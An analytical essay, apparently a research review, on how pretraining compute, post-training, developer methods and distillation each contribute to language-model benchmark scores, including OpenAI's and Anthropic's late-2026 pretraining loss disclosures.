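On MATH-500, nearly two thirds of the 89-point gain from fine-tuning disappears under lenient scoring, which doesn't penalise the base model for format. Giving the base model five tries accounts for most of the rest. Fine-tuning therefore seems to elicit abilities the base model already had, although some of the base model's answers may be memorised. Lenient scoring explains only a tenth of the gain in competition mathematics and about a hundredth in programming. With five tries, the base model still trails by 35 points in competition mathematics and 40 in programming. More tries would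 narrow these gaps, but the scores of the models without pretraining show that fine-tuning can teach much of what these tests require. The fine-tuned models also write long chains of thought, so some of the remaining gain comes from inference compute.

The remainder depends on both a developer's effort and how readily the domain responds to training. Hassid and colleagues trained the mathematics and programming models for the same number of steps, so the two gains, 43 and 48 points over the leniently scored base model, reflect similar amounts of training. For commercial models, outsiders seldom know how much training went into each domain. A large gain in mathematics could come from extensive training or from a modest amount that was very effective.

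## February to June 2026: Attainable scores at a given compute across thousands of models

Outsiders can see how high post-trained models score at each level of pretraining compute, even without knowing how much post-training each model received. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade, February 2026, later revised) estimates this limit, or "capability boundary", as the score that only the best 2 percent of post-trained models exceed at a given pretraining compute.

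The researchers took about 5,000 of their results from existing sources, mostly the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. They then ran the leaderboard's six tests on more than 2,000 other models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and other releases up to the end of 2025. Each data point pairs a post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model.

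### An upper limit instead of an average

An average over all these models would count failed experiments as heavily as successful ones. The best score at each level of compute has a different fault, because it rises with the number of models tested. If scores at one level of compute follow a bell curve with an average of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 models will score about 55 percent and the best of 1,000 about 72 percent. The 98th percentile is about 60 percent in both cases.

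A high percentile is also less sensitive to a single odd model. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 percent on BIG-Bench Hard and 48 percent on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36 and 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or narrow preparation for the test.

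To fit a curve to the 98th percentile, they use quantile regression. A model r points above the curve adds 0.98 × r to the total error, and a model r points below it adds only 0.02 × r. Raising the curve therefore reduces the error until there are 49 models below it for every model above. The curve is an S in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here y0 is the floor, y0 + L is the ceiling, and β can't be negative. This is the compute-only curve with a floor and ceiling estimated from the data, so scores can level off below 100 percent. Its midpoint is at z = −a/β. A more flexible rising curve didn't predict later models' scores any better.

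The table gives the boundary at 1e24 FLOPs, slightly more than the training compute of Llama 2 70B. The boundary comes from a fit to the leaderboard models of all periods. BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR mix questions with different numbers of options, so no single correction for guessing applies to them.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 1e24 FLOPs | Corrected for guessing | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
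| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.8 | 82.8 | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0 | not calculated | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 51.4 | Small |
| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9 | 53.9 | Large |
| MuSR | 53.5 | not calculated | Small |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 23.2 | Small |

These limits describe the models that people chose to build and submit. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B account for 633 of the leaderboard results, all at the same compute, while some other base models have only a few dozen versions. The boundary at a given compute can therefore depend on which popular base model was trained with that much compute. Models trained with a better recipe that few people had tried would also score above the boundary.

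### How far base models lie below the boundary

Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between an official base model's score and the boundary, which is the 98th percentile of scores at the same compute. They also measure the lift, the difference between a base model's score and the best score among models fine-tuned from it. The lift is better suited to a base-model baseline because the distance to the boundary also includes differences in pretraining between families. But the lift depends on a maximum, so a base model with 600 fine-tuned versions has more chances of a large lift than one with ten.

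Both measures show the same pattern across the range of compute. Base models already score fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and IFEval, where post-training raises scores most. This agrees with the contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, where scale helped factual recall and reasoning training helped mathematics most, but it is based on many more models and developers.

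The six gaps don't all mean the same thing. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit requests, such as a word limit. Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach this, so the test almost guarantees a large gap. On GPQA, the boundary at 1e24 FLOPs is only 17 points above guessing, so even a base model that guessed could gain at most 17 points by reaching it. The small gain may mean the questions were too hard for models of this size, and it is weak evidence of how GPQA scores would respond to post-training at higher compute. On MMLU-Pro, some base models had already practised multiple-choice questions before post-training, which would also narrow the gap.

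Across families, base models' scores often fall as compute rises, while the upper limit for post-trained models rises much more consistently. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since each base model contributes one score and the upper limit is based on the best of many. Still, the inconsistency across base models is a serious problem for a baseline that pools them from different developers.

Pooling model families can hide the effect of compute. In an invented example, family P has two base models, trained with 1e22 and 1e23 FLOPs, whose log-odds of a right answer are 0 and 1. Family Q has two models, trained with 1e23 and 1e24 FLOPs, with log-odds of −1 and 0. Within each family, log-odds rise by 1 per tenfold increase in compute. But a straight line fitted to all four points is flat, which wrongly suggests that compute doesn't help.

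Fitting each family separately recovers the slope of 1 but gives two thresholds, 1e22 FLOPs for P and 1e24 for Q. Within-family curves thus deal with the irregularity, but the scores don't show which threshold to use as the domain's baseline. Q's threshold is the better estimate for untargeted models if P's developer put more mathematics in the pretraining text, while P's is better if Q's developer simply used poor text.

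*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used one recipe and one kind of data to train small models of ten sizes at 11 compute budgets, from 6.5e16 to 6.5e19 FLOPs. It tested them on puzzles that require the right sequence of moves in a game. Within each size, puzzle scores rose steadily with more pretraining over the whole range. After fine-tuning on the same number of puzzles, the checkpoints with more pretraining still scored higher than others of their size, so the base scores predicted the order after fine-tuning. However, these runs used very little compute, and public families rarely have enough models for such a clean curve.

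Raw base scores can also hide an effect of scale. On MuSR, Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger base models over smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger models did clearly better. A flat base curve may therefore mean that the models can't yet use what they have learned in the form the test requires.

### Where the boundary moved

If post-training methods improve in one domain, the boundary there should rise over time at fixed compute. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard results into one period up to June 2024 and three quarterly periods from then until March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked what share of models from the next period exceeded it. If nothing had changed, about 2 percent would have done so.

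On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, between 0 and roughly 4 percent of the later models exceeded the earlier boundary in every range of compute, so these four boundaries stayed within about 2 percentage points of their intended coverage. However, a boundary that is far too high would also miss its target by only 2 points, because the share of models above it can't fall below zero. The results are therefore good evidence that later models didn't generally exceed the old boundaries, but weaker evidence that the boundaries were in the right place.

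In the highest range of compute, 13.5 percent of models from the second period exceeded the first period's boundary on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but that boundary had stopped shifting by the last comparison. The MATH boundary kept shifting through the last comparison, in which 17.5 percent of models with about 3e23 FLOPs and 9 percent of those between 1.6e24 and 3.5e24 FLOPs exceeded the previous boundary. Among models released later in 2025, the MATH boundary again rose mainly at high compute and improved little at low compute.

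Part of the rise in the boundary may reflect what one developer, Alibaba, put in its pretraining text. The range from 1.6e24 to 3.5e24 FLOPs runs almost exactly from Qwen2.5 14B to Qwen2.5 32B, both of which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens. Smaller Qwen2.5 base models could complete many MATH problems from memory. A leaderboard that counts only pretraining compute can't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of better post-training.

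Zhang and colleagues tested for one kind of contamination directly. The AIME 2025 problems became public on February 6, 2025, so only models released afterwards could have trained on them. MATH-500 is older than all the models. The researchers used MATH-500 scores to predict AIME scores and added a term for the release date:

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the problems, otherwise 0)

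If leaked AIME problems had helped the newer models, γ would be positive. For 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers say that modest contamination remains possible. Reasoning training may also have improved performance on AIME more than on the easier MATH-500, which would raise γ without any leak. Newer models may also have memorised more of MATH-500, which would make their AIME scores look low by comparison and hide an AIME leak.

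Another analysis estimates how the boundary changes over time for models of a fixed size. It models the log-odds of the 98th-percentile score as a function of log parameter count and release date, with an effect of size that can change over time. The table gives the fitted values for a 13-billion-parameter model at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest boundary | Latest boundary | Effect of size at the latest date, in log-odds |
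|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.47 |

In log-odds, the MATH boundary rose by about 6.2 and the MMLU-Pro boundary, corrected for guessing, by about 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have come close to the top in mathematics, while knowledge still depends on size. At these scores, a given proportional increase in size adds nearly three times as many points on MMLU-Pro as on MATH. The effect of size in the last column is larger for MATH, but a model at 94 percent has few points left to gain.

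Models of similar size can differ widely in training compute. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion, which takes about 19 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, so this difference would add 1.0, more than a third of the rise on that test. Extra compute could explain the rise in mathematics only if each tenfold increase added nearly 5 to the log-odds. Mathematics scores also rose so quickly that the 53.9 percent in the earlier table, which pools leaderboard models up to March 2025, is a poor guide to what developers could attain by the end of that year.

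Of the principal capabilities in the leaderboard scores, only the first, general capability, had a boundary that clearly rose with pretraining compute. So compute doesn't predict whether a model will be unusually good at mathematics or at following instructions. Scores in two domains can still rise at different rates with compute, because general capability has a different weight in each benchmark.

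### Dividing scores between compute and developers

A boundary describes the best models without showing who built them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, whose February 2026 study supplied the compute conversion used throughout these comparisons, instead estimate how much of a model's score comes from its developer. Their main regression covers 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and uses corrected MMLU-Pro scores:

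logit(s) = constant + b log10 C + period + developer + model

The period term represents progress that the whole field shares. It has one value for each of three release periods. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models. The researchers estimate it separately for ten companies and put the remaining developers into three groups by the typical compute of their models. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

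Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among compute, period and developer. They need it because these causes overlap, as large companies have more compute and may also have better methods. Suppose compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation, developers alone explain 30 percent, and both together explain 50 percent. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it enters the regression first and 20 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 30 percent. Developers add 30 or 10 points, so their share is 20 percent. With three causes, each share is the average over all six possible orders.

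| Sample | Compute | Developer and shared progress | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 models from ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

Across these samples and two further splits by compute, differences between developers account for 14 to 34 percent of the variation, and shared progress accounts for 3 to 10 percent. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets about 2.3 times as much out of each operation, and Microsoft and Nvidia get about 60 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these developers may have no advantage.

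Compute matters most at the top of the range. The next table divides two changes in log-odds among the four terms. The first is the change from the best model of the earliest period to the best model of the latest. The second is the change between two models that have similar scores (16.6 and 18.0 percent) but used very different amounts of compute.

| Contribution | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
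|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, while better methods mainly make small models more capable. The first column depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Leaving out all models with estimates from that source didn't change the main conclusions. But the best remaining model, DeepSeek V3, has a listed compute of 10^25.8 FLOPs, which matches the 6ND formula with all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. Such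 an error would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, and DeepSeek has the lowest estimate of the ten companies.

Dates explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues find shared progress equivalent to 7.5 times the compute, while Zhang and colleagues find a stable boundary. In the regression, the period term rises by 0.70 between the first period (ending September 2023) and the second (ending June 2024), then stays level until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues' earliest boundary already includes everything up to June 2024, so the shared progress had happened before their stability test began.

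### From one developer effect to several domains

A developer effect on MMLU-Pro doesn't show which subjects that developer is strong in. Suppose half of a test is mathematics and half is history. One company raises the log-odds by 0.8 in both subjects through cleaner text and a better architecture. Another raises them by about 1.6 in mathematics and not at all in history. Their scores on the whole test will be similar, so the regression will give them similar developer effects.

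Phi-2's advantage over Llama 2 was far larger in programming than in everyday common sense. Many different combinations of large and small advantages across domains could produce Microsoft's single factor of 60.

To measure targeting, researchers would need scores in several domains for the same models and a regression with an extra term:

logit(s) in domain d = constant_d + b_d log10 C + period_d + developer + developer in domain d + model

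The developer term would capture each developer's general efficiency, and the developer-by-domain term would capture how much better or worse the developer does in a domain than its general efficiency predicts. Each domain also needs its own slope. If all developers began training on synthetic mathematics in the same year, the effect would appear in the period term for mathematics instead of the developer terms.

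Mertens and colleagues repeat their analysis on 785 models with scores on the hardest MATH problems. Developer effects contribute somewhat more to progress there than on MMLU-Pro. Between the first and last periods, the share of the best model's score due to compute fell from 75 to 73 percent on MATH but rose from 77 to 88 percent on MMLU-Pro. This fits the moving MATH boundary, and both results suggest that methods and data contributed more in mathematics than on a broad exam. But MMLU-Pro also contains mathematics questions, so a comparison with a test of pure knowledge might show a larger difference.

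### Compute missing from the horizontal axis

Both studies measure resources by pretraining compute, but modern training also uses a good deal of compute in other stages. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. For such a model, the capability boundary counts only the base model's pretraining compute, however much reinforcement learning followed.

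Zhang and colleagues' analysis of leading commercial models already shows this effect. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME showed no such pattern. Performance in mathematics still depended on resources, but pretraining compute had become a poor measure of them.

Counting the missing operations would correct only part of this. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, the total would double. At a slope of 0.79, doubling compute adds 0.24 to the log-odds, or about 6 points near the middle of the curve. Even with a slope twice as steep, the doubling would account for less than a tenth of the rise in the 13-billion-parameter MATH boundary. Most of that rise must come from what the models learned in training, from longer answers, or from help that smaller models got from larger ones.

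Mertens and colleagues avoid part of the problem by excluding ten reasoning models, because their data don't record the compute these models use while answering. When they put the models back, the Shapley shares stayed the same, but scale explained less of the progress at the frontier. Ten models among more than 800 could hardly change the shares, so the unchanged shares are weak evidence about a period in which most leading models reason at length.

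The 6ND formula for training compute omits the compute another model used to generate synthetic training text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. Suppose a developer trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, half of them generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. Training takes 6 × 3e9 × 1e12 = 1.8e22 FLOPs. Generating the synthetic half takes 2 × 70e9 × 5e11 = 7e22 FLOPs, nearly four times as much.

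The synthetic text used to train the Phi models could explain some of Microsoft's factor of 60, but probably not all of it. If every token were synthetic and used once, the model that generated the text would need about 177 times as many parameters as the model trained on it to explain the whole factor. For Phi-2, that is nearly 480 billion parameters. Reusing text or mixing in ordinary web pages would make the required model larger. The rest of the advantage could come from the quality of the text, which depends on the compute used to train the generating model.

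Distillation raises the same difficulty for Nvidia, the other company with a factor of about 60. Mertens and colleagues list Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOPs, a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute for about the same score. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The listed figure matches the compute for the retraining alone. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, almost 300 times the listed figure. With that training included, Minitron 4B used about six times the compute of Flan-UL2.

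How much of the parent's compute to count depends on the question. A developer that already owns a large model can make many small ones from it, and does save compute by doing so. Someone who wants to know how much compute an ability takes from scratch has to include the parent's. Mertens and colleagues name teacher models as one possible source of developer effects, so their result is compatible with both readings. But part of what they attribute to a developer's methods is compute the developer used to train another model.

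The same omission distorts the curves of base models, because developers distil small models more often than large ones. For example, Meta used larger Llama 3.1 models to train Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which are both in the leaderboard data. If the log-odds without a teacher were −1 at 1e22 FLOPs and 1 at 1e24, the slope would be 1 and the threshold 1e23. If a teacher raised the smaller model's log-odds to 0, the slope would fall to 0.5 and the threshold to 1e22. If the teacher helps in mathematics but hardly at all in factual recall, which needs parameters the small model lacks, only the mathematics curve shifts. Mathematics then looks easier and less dependent on scale than it was for models trained without a teacher.

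## November and December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the loss of their base models

Leading companies rarely let outsiders test a model before post-training, so most base-model curves stop well short of the frontier. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of base models they had trained over several years, including some they had not released. These figures help show how much of the frontier's progress happened before post-training, though they don't measure performance in any particular domain.

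OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published first, releasing *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on November 22. He argues that the techniques aimed at specific capabilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, even though modern AI looks like a collection of those techniques. He also proposes that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor AI systems well enough.

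### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of L therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the right token.

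*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists approximate losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The middle column shows each loss converted into a probability.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
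| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |

The list resembles a set of thresholds for different domains, with loss in place of compute, but it describes what people observed after the models existed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People also usually observed these abilities in finished models, so post-training may have contributed to them.

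*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain at METR (2026), fits two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

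The ratio of the later slope to the early one is less certain than the recent fall in loss. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, which is roughly the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The early line therefore averages one large drop with a long, nearly level stretch. As thezvi notes, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the much larger GPT-4.5 did better than either. Starting the fit at GPT-4 would probably make the early slope flatter and the ratio larger. The later slope would change much less, and at that rate loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months.

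### Why loss fell faster in 2026

One possible cause is that AI systems now help with the research. 杨 reports Pachocki's view that models have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that this could bring many basic advances in quick succession as early as 2027. Neither that forecast nor the loss data can show how much of the 2026 improvement came from AI's ideas rather than those of human researchers.

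OpenAI may also have been catching up on delayed work. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, its progress came mostly from post-training and reasoning models. Better data and model designs could have accumulated during those years and entered the base models together in 2026. Anthropic's curve somewhat supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in its loss should slow once the delayed improvements are used up, whereas it could continue or speed up if AI research assistance is the main cause.

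Part of the acceleration could come from the measurement. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the losses on a file of 1,000 tokens add up to 910, an average of 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, the average rises to 0.96, even though the model predicts the file equally well. The change of tokenizer could therefore have hidden an improvement in GPT-4o, making the early curve too flat and the acceleration too large. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer that produces shorter tokens.

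The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Every model predicts the same text, which removes some of the noise, but a small sample of one company's code can still favour models trained on similar code. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and has objected that newer models train with more focus on code. A larger share of code would lower the loss on this sample without necessarily improving prediction of other text. In controlled runs by Roberts and colleagues, adding code lowered the loss on code more than moving to the next compute budget did.

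*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) tests whether the choice of text matters. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one instead of another barely changed his main result. This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole acceleration. However, Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

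### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4 with his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

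The table below gives the figures behind that objection. The losses and AECI values come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article. AECI is Anthropic's internal score for overall capability, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains. The last column gives the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

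| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss falls by 0.002 and AECI rises by 22 points. Loss falls 14 times as much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, by 0.028, but AECI rises by only 10 points. If GPT-4.5's whole gain came from its lower loss, each reduction of 0.001 would add about 0.36 points, and the fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would explain less than 1 of the 22 points. The true share may be even smaller, because OpenAI also used new post-training techniques for GPT-4.5.

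The two indices differ by no more than about 2 points for any of these models, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of index. On ECI, o3 scores 18 points above GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scores 9 points above it. Epoch AI gives a confidence interval of 144 to 149 for o3 and 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5, so it is fairly certain that o3 ranks higher. GPT-4o's interval is wider, from 118 to 131, so the sizes of both models' leads over it are much less certain.

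Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of o3's gain either. The ECI scores for o1 and o3 use their high reasoning settings, and the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows 64,000 tokens of thinking. Some of these models' advantage therefore comes from inference compute, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. ECI also relies heavily on programming and mathematics, so an index with more factual questions would probably put GPT-4.5 closer to o3.

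The same pattern appears over a longer period. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126 on ECI and GPT-5.2 scores 152, with little change in loss. That rise of 26 points, about 9.5 a year, is too large to attribute to a few unusual models.

Ivanov's 19 downloadable models allow a broader estimate. He fitted an equation of the form

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

Here b is the effect of loss, and c is the improvement per year between models with the same loss. The equation explains 90 percent of the variation in ECI. The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast as overall progress.

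The release date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering loss, such as reinforcement learning, longer answers and practice on benchmark tasks. Its effect therefore estimates progress that loss doesn't measure, only part of which came from targeted work. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading commercial models.

Differences in loss don't always reflect differences in ability. Kaplan points out that a company could make its loss look worse by changing how it trains or tests a model, without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be highly capable.

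Pretraining still matters to Anthropic's progress. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). As with GPT-4.5, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better base model, because post-training may also have improved.

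### Why the capability indices didn't jump in 2026

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster in February 2026, its finished models should have begun improving faster too. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in its trend at that time. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect of better pretraining and better use of tokens.

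For example, suppose better use of output tokens adds 12 points a year until 2026 and 4 points a year afterwards, while pretraining adds 2 points a year until 2026 and 10 afterwards. The index rises by 14 points a year throughout, even though pretraining progress has become five times as fast. These numbers are invented, but the explanation does require gains from token use to slow down at about the time pretraining gains speed up. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from token use to pretraining, but the data don't show whether it did. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

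The explanation also fits what happened in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's best ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later, whereas others credit AI coding assistants for the second acceleration.

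If that is right, comparing companies' scores at a single date can mislead. A company that starts reinforcement learning earlier may lead in mathematics and programming for a year without having a better base model. Comparing the companies' losses might reveal this, but the published losses are on different scales.

### From loss to the difficulty of a domain

Neither company plots loss against training compute, which a compute-only baseline requires. Raschka said he would love to see OpenAI's graph with FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Without that, readers can't tell whether a lower loss comes from more compute or from a better architecture or a different mixture of training text.

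Estimating the compute from the loss doesn't work well either. Some of the loss is unavoidable, and 杨 reports that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's limitations. The next table shows how much more compute it would take to go from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 under three assumed floors, using the earlier estimate that halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute.

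| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at 0.91 | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 73× |

The same fall in loss could thus correspond to 3 or 73 times the compute, even if the training recipe stayed the same. The scaling estimate adds uncertainty because researchers derived it from other models and other text.

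Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOPs in a single training run, and often far less, as 机器之心 reports. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4e27 FLOPs for GPT-4.5. If both figures are right, Anthropic trained more capable models with less than a fortieth of the compute. The GPT-4.5 estimate may be far too high, and an error that large could badly distort a frontier curve. McCandlish's upper limit for most of the year's models also isn't enough to place any one of them on the horizontal axis.

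The choice of text is a more basic problem. oaoage reports that each company measured loss on its own code, so neither curve shows how quickly the models improved at predicting legal documents, medical writing or fiction. Ivanov's strong correlations don't settle this, because two losses can correlate perfectly and still fall at very different rates. If the loss on code fell from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 across three models while the loss on fiction fell from 2.00 to 1.99 to 1.98, the two would correlate perfectly, but the loss on code would have fallen ten times as much. Held and colleagues found in controlled runs that the gaps between subjects changed with compute.

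The companies' curves also can't be combined into a single curve with more points. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. Even the shapes can mislead, because a company whose sample contains more unavoidable loss will show a smaller proportional fall for the same improvement. If several companies measured their base models on the same new texts from many domains, and adjusted for their tokenizers, they could avoid these problems without publishing the models.

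An overall capability index can't fill in the missing domains, since it hides contrasts such as GPT-4.5's lead over o1 in factual recall. Separate indices for each domain would help, but their scales need care too. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used the same logistic form as the compute-only curve, with an AI model's ability θ in place of log compute, and a slope a and difficulty b for each question:

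logit(chance of a right answer) = a × (θ − b)

Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make the results comparable with ECI.

This rescaling removes some of the difference between domains. Suppose θ rises by 6 in mathematics between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but by 1.5 in history. On a typical question with a = 1, the log-odds of a right answer rise four times as much in mathematics. After rescaling, both domains show a rise of exactly 20 points. The indices can still show whether progress within a domain is speeding up. Comparing the amount of progress between domains requires the abilities before rescaling, measured with questions that separate models equally sharply in each domain.
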